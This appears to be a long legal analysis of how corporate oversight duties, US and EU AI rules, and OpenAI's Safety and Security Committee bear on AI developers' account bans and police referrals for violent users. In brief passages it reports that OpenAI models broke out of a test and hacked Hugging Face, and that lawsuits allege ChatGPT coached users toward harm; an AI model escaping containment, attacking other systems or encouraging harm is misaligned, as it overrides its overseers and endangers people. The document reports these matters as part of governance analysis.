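The directors would reply that no law required the company to call the police. Blue Bell and Boeing operated under detailed federal safety rules, and AmSouth's employees had broken a law that required them to report suspicious customers. A developer that declines to report an American user's violent conversation may have made a terrible mistake without violating any statute, so its directors are in a position closer to that of SolarWinds's directors. They would add that the killer was a customer who made his own choice, whereas the listeria was in Blue Bell's own product.

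They would also say that they had a safety system, just not one for this danger. I think the case would largely turn on how broadly the judge defined the risk. A board that studies every model before launch has plainly made an effort if the risk is "AI safety", but none if it is "users who plan to kill people". The first Boeing case helps the shareholder somewhat, because Boeing's directors had systems for overseeing financial and legal risks and the judge still asked about aircraft safety specifically. But aircraft were Boeing's main product, while conversations about planned violence are a tiny part of what a chatbot handles.

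The directors would probably win if they had never thought about the matter and no law required a referral. They would be at much greater risk of losing if the head of investigations had warned them that managers were rejecting credible threats and they had done nothing. The risk would be greater still if the failure to report was illegal.

A modest reporting system would remove most of the legal risk. Management could send a committee quarterly counts of bans for violence, police referrals and rejected recommendations, along with a few difficult cases. The directors would have to read the reports and follow up on serious problems, but a court would leave the choice of referral threshold to them, even if they chose a poor one.

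The duty of oversight gives directors very little reason to worry about wrongful bans. A wrongful ban rarely breaks American law and costs the company almost nothing, so a shareholder would struggle to show either a violation or a loss. Failing to act on a dangerous user, however, can lead to a massacre and hundreds of millions of dollars in damages. A board concerned only with its own liability would therefore push staff towards a stricter policy, even if it wrongly banned many more people.

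### Officers

Officers owe a duty of oversight too. In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that shareholders had adequately alleged a breach by the global chief people officer of McDonald's, who was accused of ignoring signs of sexual harassment at the company. Micheletti (2023), in *Corporate Officers, Like Directors, Owe a Duty of Oversight*, calls this the first Delaware decision on whether officers owe this duty. On 1 March, Laster dismissed the claims against the directors (Goodwin, 2023). They had learned of the problem and taken steps against it, including new policies and training, so he saw no bad faith.

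According to McDermott's *Court of Chancery Holds That Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight*, an officer's duty of oversight normally covers only the officer's own area, although a particularly egregious red flag may require action outside it. At an AI developer, the officer in charge of enforcement would have to collect information about dangerous users and report serious problems upward. The chief financial officer would usually have no such duty, but might have to act after finding evidence that staff were deleting threats without reading them.

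The McDonald's ruling could matter more for bans and referrals than the cases about directors, because officers are much closer to these decisions and can't easily claim ignorance. It also gives officers a personal reason to report problems to the board. It doesn't help reviewers, who aren't officers and still need another way to raise concerns when a manager won't listen.

### What changes for a public benefit corporation

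Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) owe the same duty of oversight as directors of other corporations. They must also weigh profit against the interests of other people, who would include a user's former colleagues whom the user is threatening, and users who lose their accounts through no fault of their own.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance that Delaware's PBC statute requires, and they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million where that is less. OpenAI's nonprofit parent owns far more than 2% of the business, but it can replace the directors without going to court. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware create separate duties.

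Shareholders who do qualify would struggle to win the claim. A court must accept the balance the directors struck if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved the decision. A board would easily meet this test whether it chose a high referral threshold to protect users' privacy or a low one to protect the public. The statute also provides that a failure to balance these interests is not bad faith unless the company's charter makes it so.

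PBC status mostly gives directors more discretion. They can hire more reviewers or ban lucrative customers without having to show that shareholders will eventually profit. PBC status might also strengthen a shareholder's argument that safety is mission critical. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, so its directors would find it hard to argue that safety is a minor concern. They could still argue that this purpose concerns the technology as a whole and not the handling of a few hundred violent users.

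### Shareholder suits so far

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). Shareholders have started to bring such claims. On 11 November 2026, shareholder Phil Rosen sued 13 directors and officers of Alphabet, Google's parent, in a federal court in California. Rosen alleges that the board ignored red flags while Google unlawfully trained its models on creative works, images and voiceprints (Eslinger, 2026, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*).

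Rosen's suit concerns alleged violations of copyright law and an Illinois law on biometric data, not account bans or police referrals. Because it alleges that laws were broken, it avoids the problem that defeated the SolarWinds shareholders. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rosen v. Pichai* (2026), the suit also asks for changes to Alphabet's governance, including effective oversight of compliance with those laws. Nobody has tested the allegations in court. No shareholder appears to have sued an AI developer's directors for failing to oversee how staff handle violent users.

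Other plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over closely related matters. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* mentions more than 30 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and suits by eight states alleging that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. California's attorney general filed another suit on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. His complaint concerns testing rather than the treatment of users, and alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models "without proper oversight", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

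These plaintiffs are suing the company and are not asking its directors to repay it, but their cases could make it easier for a shareholder to seek that repayment. A large judgment would give the company a loss to recover, and a court could find that OpenAI broke the law, a finding the SolarWinds shareholders lacked. The lawsuits are also warnings to directors. A director who learns of 30 claims about one shooting and never asks how the company now handles such users would have trouble defending that failure if another shooting occurred.

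### American rules for frontier developers

The newer rules settle some questions that Delaware law leaves open. They differ a good deal in what they require of directors, and only the EU's Digital Services Act covers ordinary account bans.

| Rule | Date | Role for directors | Bans and police referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Receive employees' safety disclosures at least quarterly | Only in connection with catastrophic risk |
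| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Left to the developer | Only in connection with catastrophic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | Oversee systemic risk, unless another independent body does | Only as a way of reducing systemic risk |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | Independent committee receives reports | Not mentioned |
| EU Digital Services Act | Fully in force since 17 February 2024 | Approve risk policies yearly, at the largest services | Yes, where the service falls under the Act |

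California's SB 53 places its main duties on companies that develop very large AI models and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices, but the company can decide whether those practices include a board vote.

The statute is more specific about employee reports. A large developer must let certain staff report dangers anonymously, and it must share their reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it. Managers can't lawfully close this channel, which is close to the confidential one a board committee would want for police referrals.

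The channel probably wouldn't help our reviewer with the violent user, though. It is for employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, and they may use it to report catastrophic risks or breaches of the statute. To count as catastrophic, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A user who describes a plan to shoot his former colleagues falls outside this definition, even if he is likely to carry it out.

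SB 53 contains something like a compulsory police referral. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police, within 24 hours. But "critical safety incident" covers events such as a loss of control over a model or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so the duty hardly ever applies to one violent user. Each violation of the statute carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

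Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. It requires large developers to publish a framework for severe risks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but it has no equivalent of California's quarterly reports to directors. Illinois's SB 315 addresses audits, which could give directors a check on what management tells them. But if auditors only had to compare a developer's conduct with its framework for catastrophic risks, they would have no reason to review its records of account bans.

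A developer could extend these laws to its referral threshold by writing the threshold into the framework it publishes under SB 53. A shareholder could then argue that ignoring the threshold breached a statute, so the company's lawyers would probably advise against including it.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord comes closest to requiring a board safety committee, but it is voluntary. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026 under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company promised to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and designate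 an independent committee of directors to oversee these measures.

The committee is to receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the auditors, and to make sure the company fixes any problems they find. This resembles the three lines model. None of the four layers gives the committee a stated power to block a release.

The controls concern models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend) in "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also have to prevent models from hacking other systems. The commitment doesn't mention bans or police referrals. It is about whether the technology works as intended, and a developer whose model behaves well may still have a careless referral policy. "Areas like" could include violence by users, but only on a generous reading.

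The White House announced no enforcement mechanism for the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. The promises may still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that advertised an independent committee it never created might be one of them. Trump left the Commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

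Delaware law gives the Accord some indirect force as well. Once a committee receives auditors' reports, its members can't say they couldn't have known about a problem. If an auditor writes that the company's controls are failing and the committee does nothing, a shareholder has some basis for a red-flags claim.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots. Its duties for new models of this type have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

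The safety chapter's commitment on allocating responsibility requires a signatory to define who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. The commitment assigns oversight to the management body in its supervisory function, which for an American company means roughly the board of directors, or to another suitable independent body. The signatory must also give the people responsible enough money, staff and information. A company that named a safety committee but gave it no access to test results would break this commitment.

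Systemic risks under the Code include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Bans can be a safeguard against these risks. If a developer relies on vetting and removing users to keep terrorists from getting information about pathogens from a model, the body that oversees systemic risk should ask whether the removals work. It has no similar duty to ask about users banned by mistake, such as a novelist. Signatories must also report serious incidents, including deaths their model contributed to, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. This report comes after the harm and doesn't replace a warning to the police.

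### The Digital Services Act and chatbots

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is much more useful to a banned user, if it covers the service. Under Article 17, a company that closes an account because the user's content was illegal or broke its terms must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the ban.

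Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives the user at least six months to complain through a free internal system. The company must reverse an unjustified ban without undue delay. It can't leave decisions on complaints entirely to software. Qualified staff must supervise them, though these staff may belong to the department that imposed the ban. Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to a certified outside body. That body can't impose a binding settlement, so the company may keep the account closed even if the body rules in the user's favour. The user can still go to court.

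Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide, at their request. Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which also disseminate that information to the public. A social network is clearly both. A user banned over a private conversation with a chatbot would have trouble relying on Articles 20 and 21, because the conversation is not public. A user banned for something he published through the same company, such as a custom chatbot in a public gallery, would have a much better case. OpenAI already accepts that both complaint routes are open for certain decisions.

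Whether a private chatbot is a hosting service under the DSA is disputed. It stores prompts, uploaded files and old conversations so that users can return to them, which supports applying Article 17. But people mainly use a chatbot to generate text, and the model's answers are not information that the user provided. The DSA's categories were designed for websites and social networks, and they fit chatbots badly.

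The answer greatly affects police referrals because of Article 18. A hosting service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting that someone has committed, is committing or is likely to commit a crime that threatens a person's life or safety. The danger doesn't have to be imminent. OpenAI's threshold leaves some doubt about whether to refer the man who plans to attack his former workplace in three months. If he lived in France and ChatGPT counted as a hosting service, the company would have to report him as soon as it suspected that he was likely to carry out the attack.

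A legal duty of this kind would also limit the discretion of directors of Delaware companies. They may weigh privacy against safety when the law leaves the choice to the company, but they can't knowingly let it ignore Article 18. The same limit applies to Article 17 and wrongful bans. If a board learned that staff were closing thousands of European accounts without giving proper reasons, a shareholder could point to both a breach of law and a possible loss, since fines under the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

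The DSA assigns duties to directors only at the largest services. The Commission can designate a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large", and Article 41 then requires a compliance function that is independent of operations. Its head reports directly to the management body and can't be removed without that body's approval. At least once a year, the management body must review and approve the company's policies for dealing with systemic risks, which include threats to public security and to freedom of expression. Directors of a designated service would therefore have to consider both missed cases and wrongful bans. OpenAI has reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, well above the threshold, but a designation confined to search might leave most private conversations outside these duties.

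## What OpenAI's documents say about its Safety and Security Committee

The law mostly lets AI developers decide what their safety committees control. At OpenAI, the powers of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) come from the company's own documents and from promises it made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. These give the committee strong authority over model releases. But neither the agreement with California nor OpenAI's announcements about the committee mention account bans or police referrals, so any authority it has over them must come from more general wording.

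### From advice to a veto

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had dismantled the company's earlier safety team weeks before. Four directors sat on the committee: Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Bret Taylor, who chaired it. Five senior employees were also members, including the chief scientist and the head of security.

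According to OpenAI (2024), the committee would make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions for the company's "projects and operations". Its original remit was broad enough to include banning users and calling the police, which are surely operations, but it could only advise. It also partly reviewed its own members' work, since the employees on it ran the teams whose safeguards it had to assess.

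The committee spent its first 90 days on that assessment. Its recommendations included making OpenAI's safety oversight independent, and the board agreed. Altman left the committee in September 2024 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*), and the new list of members included neither Taylor nor any employees. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed on, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June.

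The new committee gained the authority, along with the full board, to delay a release. OpenAI also promised that the committee would approve a new framework setting the criteria for launches. The committee would now oversee the processes that guide "model development and deployment", which sounds narrower than the earlier "projects and operations", although OpenAI added that it would oversee these "among other things".

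The nonprofit's directors set out the committee's actual powers the day before the public announcement, in a unanimous written consent, which every director signs in place of a vote at a meeting. OpenAI has not published the consent.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) recounts that in December 2024, OpenAI proposed letting its for-profit business run itself while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The nonprofit's committee would then have had no company to oversee. Both attorneys general, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control and the business would become a PBC. When the attorneys general agreed in October not to oppose the restructuring, they made the SSC's continued existence and powers part of the agreement.

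### What OpenAI promised California

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI's nonprofit, dated 27 October 2025, is the most detailed public account of these powers. Delaware obtained very similar commitments.

Paragraph 9 keeps the Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit. A committee of a parent's board can't normally give orders to a subsidiary's managers, so the nonprofit and the company had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

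The right covers only safety and security actions "as described above". This seems to refer to the committee's remit, which the memorandum describes with the same phrase, "model development and deployment". The right must also be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. If the SSC had been approving releases but never changes to the rules on bans, OpenAI could argue that it did not need to start submitting those changes.

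Under paragraph 11, the SSC can require the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. Suppose tests show that a new model falls just short of the threshold for dangerous biological knowledge. The company's rules would let management launch it, but the SSC could hold it back or insist on closer monitoring of users who ask about pathogens. The nonprofit can change these powers without the attorney general's consent, but it must notify him in advance of any material change.

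The memorandum gives the committee both a right of approval and the power to order a halt, and the voting rules are not public, so it is unclear whether a tied vote would stop a launch or let it go ahead.

Paragraph 10 requires the SSC's chair to sit on the nonprofit's board and bars him from sitting on the company's. The chair, Kolter, may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He also receives the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they are told about AI safety. He can therefore see much of what the directors know, but nobody has to tell him about matters that managers have kept from them, which could include violent users.

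### Only the mission counts

Under paragraph 8, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security issues, not shareholders' profits "or any other interest". That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. For these issues, the rule replaces the balancing of interests that Delaware normally expects of a public benefit corporation's directors.

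For example, OpenAI's directors might consider lowering the threshold for police referrals, so that staff would report a man who plans to attack his former workplace in three months. An executive might warn them that customers who value their privacy will leave. If police referrals count as a safety issue, the directors would have to ignore the lost revenue.

The mission is much less helpful with the rest of the decision. Humanity includes both the people the man might kill and the harmless users the police would visit under a lower threshold, so a director could sincerely believe that either a strict policy or a lenient one served the mission. Read literally, paragraph 8 would let directors consider users' privacy only as part of what benefits humanity, not for its own sake.

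The rule also applies only to directors, not to the staff who handle cases. If an executive rejects a referral for fear of bad publicity and the board never hears about it, no director has considered an interest that the rule forbids them to consider.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed all references to safety from the mission statement in its 2025 tax form. Paragraph 8 still binds the directors despite this change, because the memorandum ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

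California can enforce the memorandum in a San Francisco court, but because the memorandum applies only to the attorney general and OpenAI, a banned user or a victim's family would have little chance of suing under it. The attorney general can also use other laws, as he did in November 2026 when he sued over the Hugging Face hack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the nonprofit and the company as defendants. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

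### The two frameworks

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is safe to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Management then makes the decision, and the Safety and Security Committee reviews it.

OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, despite promising to review it at least once a year. In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain points out that the framework reflects neither the split between the nonprofit and the company nor the SSC's power to demand safeguards even when the thresholds don't require them. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. By early September it had not done so, even though it had classified its model Astra as having critical cyber capabilities, a level for which the framework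 set out no safeguards.

A second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, dates from May 2026. OpenAI wrote it to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking it. Its commitments are weaker than those in the Preparedness Framework. It doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group the same responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards, and it says only that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside evaluators, whereas the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to working with them. Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework watered down and doubts OpenAI's commitment to whatever was left out. That may be unfair, since the Preparedness Framework remains in effect and any company's lawyers will try to keep the legally enforceable document short. But OpenAI's stronger commitments are still in the document that is harder to enforce.

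Both frameworks address severe risks from models. The most serious level in the Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical research, cyberattacks and AI research, so it does not cover a user who plans to shoot his former colleagues. As under the EU Code, account bans would matter only where the company relied on them to contain a severe risk.

### Does the committee's authority reach bans and referrals?

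On a narrow reading, deploying a model means launching it. The SSC would then oversee testing and launch, while banning users would be part of running the service afterwards. The powers that the documents describe most precisely, which concern delaying or halting releases, support this reading. Paragraph 7 of the memorandum gives weaker support. It lists six kinds of decision that need the nonprofit's written approval, such as selling major assets or changing the company's stated mission. The list doesn't include changes to the usage rules or the referral threshold, although the SSC's approval right is separate from the list and could cover more.

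Deployment, read broadly, lasts as long as people use a model, so deploying it safely includes watching for dangerous users and removing them. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement fits this reading because it promised that the committee would receive reports on monitoring after release.

Paragraph 12 of the memorandum also supports the broader reading of "deployment". In it, OpenAI promises to keep reducing risks to "teens and others" in connection with the development and deployment of AI. A chatbot mainly endangers teenagers while they are talking to it, long after its launch, so "deployment" here must include ordinary use. Nearly the same phrase appears three paragraphs earlier, and it would be odd if it meant only the launch there. But OpenAI makes this promise as a whole company, and the paragraph gives the SSC no part in keeping it. OpenAI also promises only to "continue" its efforts,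 without naming any.

Paragraph 8 is broader still, covering safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise". It treats the SSC's decisions as examples of these issues and does not mention models. The Delaware Department of Justice similarly calls the SSC "a critical decision maker" on safety and security for the whole enterprise. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the committee governs the safety and security practices "of all of OpenAI". In ordinary English, those practices would include closing the account of a man planning a shooting. But "all of OpenAI" may simply mean both the nonprofit and the company.

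Account bans fit the broad reading of "deployment" better than police referrals do. Deciding who may use a model is a natural part of deploying it, and OpenAI could treat a ban like any other limit on access. A police referral gives the government information about a user, possibly after he has lost access to every model. A lawyer could therefore accept that "deployment" includes bans and still deny that it includes referrals. Paragraph 8 and the words "and others" in paragraph 12 offer better arguments for committee oversight of referrals. The argument from paragraph 8 is that a threatened shooting is a safety issue whether or not it has much to do with a model.

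The public documents probably allow the SSC to ask for reports on bans and referrals, and it could almost certainly demand better enforcement as a condition of launching a model. The documents give much less support to the idea that it can decide these matters itself. Nothing public shows that management needs the committee's approval to change the referral threshold, or that the committee could order staff to restore an account or call the police.

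The consent of 15 September 2024 and the contract between the nonprofit and the company would probably answer the question. The memorandum quotes one line of the consent, introduced by the word "including", so the rest may grant further powers. The contract should show which of the company's actions need approval. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract. OpenAI had published neither document when Not For Private Gain called for their release in September 2026. The campaigners also noted that OpenAI had never publicly explained what it thinks "safety and security" covers.

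Even the contract might leave some doubt, because it has to follow the practice before the restructuring. Resolving that doubt would require finding out what the committee did before October 2025, probably from its minutes. If the minutes showed that it had regularly reviewed the policy on violent users, the case for the broad reading would be much stronger.

The nonprofit's directors could also remove the doubt themselves by voting to give the SSC authority over the referral threshold, notifying California, and amending the contract if necessary. The company would have to agree to an amendment, but the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so a refusal is unlikely to last.

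If the narrow reading is correct, responsibility for bans and referrals stays with the company's board, which has promised to set up an Audit & Risk Committee of only independent directors. That committee could oversee enforcement, but Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that it exists, and a committee with that name might well spend its time on the company's accounts and financial risks. Quite possibly, no group of directors at OpenAI has bans as part of its job.

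### Who sits on the committee

The nonprofit controls the company by choosing the company's directors, and so far it has mostly chosen members of its own board. When the restructuring took effect, the nonprofit had eight directors, including Altman, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In July 2026 it added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. If nobody has left since, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee.

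OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. This has some merit, since directors who attend both boards know the company's plans without relying on a summary. The overlap becomes a problem when the boards' interests differ. A director could approve a launch schedule as a member of the company's board and later be asked to halt that launch as a member of the SSC. Under paragraph 8, the director must ignore profits on safety issues in both roles, but halting the launch would still mean admitting that the earlier decision was wrong.

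Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. That now looks too strong for releases, since Kolter has testified that the SSC twice formally requested delays. Not For Private Gain argues more carefully that the nonprofit's power to appoint the company's directors means little if the directors on both boards are loyal mainly to the company. It adds that shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, which might discourage a director from putting safety first.

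The nonprofit also has money at stake, because it holds 26% of the company and will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC towards faster launches. A single ban hardly affects the share price, so the incentive would be far weaker there, but it might influence a decision about how many people to report to the police.

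Two directors, Vélez and Vince, also run companies that are OpenAI customers, and OpenAI profiles those companies on its website. OpenAI counts most of its directors as independent, and Altman was the only one who worked for the company. But under the memorandum, the company's board itself judges whether outside interests compromise a director's independence. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, and the company's chief compliance officer helps give that training.

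Paragraph 14 was meant to reduce the overlap slightly by requiring that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one "current" nonprofit director besides the SSC's chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, weeks before that deadline, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

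Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's version of the promise, which requires two directors who are not on the company's board. California's wording is less clear. If "current" means someone who was a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum, one of those directors still had to leave the company's board, and *Our structure* did say that a director would "transition" off it. If it means anyone who is a director when the year ends, Christiano qualifies. The second interpretation seems more sensible, because someone who has never served on the company's board is probably more independent than someone who has just left it.

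Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI aligned with human interests. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He asks the public to judge the company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, the SSC deserves little credit for powers defined in unpublished documents.

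If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, the three other members from 2024, are still on the committee, it now has five members. Those three also sit on the company's board, and they could outvote Kolter and Christiano. The members' expertise is also better suited to decisions about model releases than to enforcement. Kolter and Christiano can question a safety evaluation as experts, but neither is known for work on judging whether an angry user will become violent. D'Angelo may have the most relevant experience, since he runs Quora, a question-and-answer site that has to moderate its users.

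### Staff

All the members are part-time, so how much they can check depends on their staff. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI promised the committee regular contact with the company's safety and security teams. Those teams can explain their work but are poorly placed to audit it.

Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the nonprofit board's view prevails. The SSC could use this to borrow a few employees to reread samples of ban files and rejected police referrals, as long as they reported to the committee during that work. It could also ask for outside experts on threats of violence, though the paragraph doesn't clearly require the company to pay for them.

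Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it has hired several people to give away money. Asked about staff for safety research at a trial in 2026, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was right that the nonprofit doesn't do research. But the same answer about oversight would leave the company to check itself, and there is no public sign that anyone else checks its decisions on bans and referrals.

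## How other AI developers' governance documents compare

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a model's release. Almost no other developer's safety framework gives directors a comparable power. Anthropic relies mainly on an outside trust that elects a majority of its directors. The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI leave most safety decisions to executives. All these documents contain much less information about who controls account bans and police referrals.

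### Scoring 12 frameworks

The most detailed comparison comes from Stelling and colleagues. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The researchers assessed the 12 that had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six others, including Mistral, had made the same promise but had not published a framework.

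Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on every criterion. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the practice, 25% means it gives a few details, and 90% means it describes the practice comprehensively. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

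OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% on the criterion for board risk committees, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. On the criterion for oversight bodies outside the board, Anthropic scored 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind scored 10% for a reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and the other companies scored zero.

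Stelling and colleagues conclude that three developers had board-level risk committee oversight, but only two of them, OpenAI and Naver, had such committees. The third, Anthropic, scored 25% without one because its full board approved changes to the framework and received reports on models' capabilities and safeguards.

OpenAI and Naver have identical scores but give their boards different powers. At OpenAI, management decides and the board can reverse the decision afterwards. At Naver, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. Naver's arrangement looks stronger, but the company scored only 10% for reporting risks to senior managers and the board. A committee without dependable information could approve a dangerous model without knowing it was dangerous.

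Anthropic scored highest on governance as a whole, with 49%, followed by G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. The median was 20%. A developer that copied the best practice on every governance criterion would score 75%, so most of the practices already exist at one company or another. OpenAI has a committee of directors, Anthropic has an executive responsible for risk, and G42 has a management risk committee and promises annual external audits, but no developer has all four.

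G42's second place calls for some caution because the researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework. SaferAI's involvement had little effect on the board results, where G42 did badly. G42's "Frontier AI Governance Board" consists of company lawyers and risk managers, not its directors.

### What a score can show

The scores measure what companies promise in one document. A board can order managers to withhold a model whether or not the safety framework mentions it, so a low score doesn't mean that directors lack power. A good framework would make somebody responsible for considering whether to withhold a model, and would ensure that directors received the test results before launch.

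A high score doesn't mean that directors use their power, either. In its framework, xAI promised to share the results of its evaluations, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish them. Stelling and colleagues also concede that their criteria assess whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a framework could score 90% even if the committee it set up approved every launch after a ten-minute discussion.

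The scores are even weaker evidence about enforcement against users, because a company could close the accounts of thousands of harmless people without lowering its score.

### A broader index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies more broadly. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. The experts used public evidence from before 3 June 2026 and the companies' survey answers. Four companies, including xAI, did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

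The index gave Anthropic a B for governance, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. It doesn't cover Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues put the last three in the opposite order, with xAI at 16%, Meta at 15% and Google DeepMind at 12%. Those gaps are too small to mean much, but the two sources do disagree about xAI. A company can publish a decent account of its governance and still give outside experts little reason to trust how it behaves. The institute also considers conduct, and it criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement even though Meta's whistleblowing policy reads reasonably well.

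The index is harder to check than the study because each expert weighs the evidence as they see fit, and the Future of Life Institute averages the grades and keeps individual grades confidential. Stelling and colleagues publish their reasons for all 780 scores in the study. A reader can therefore find out why Anthropic scored 25% for board committees in the study, but can't trace its B in the index to any particular power.

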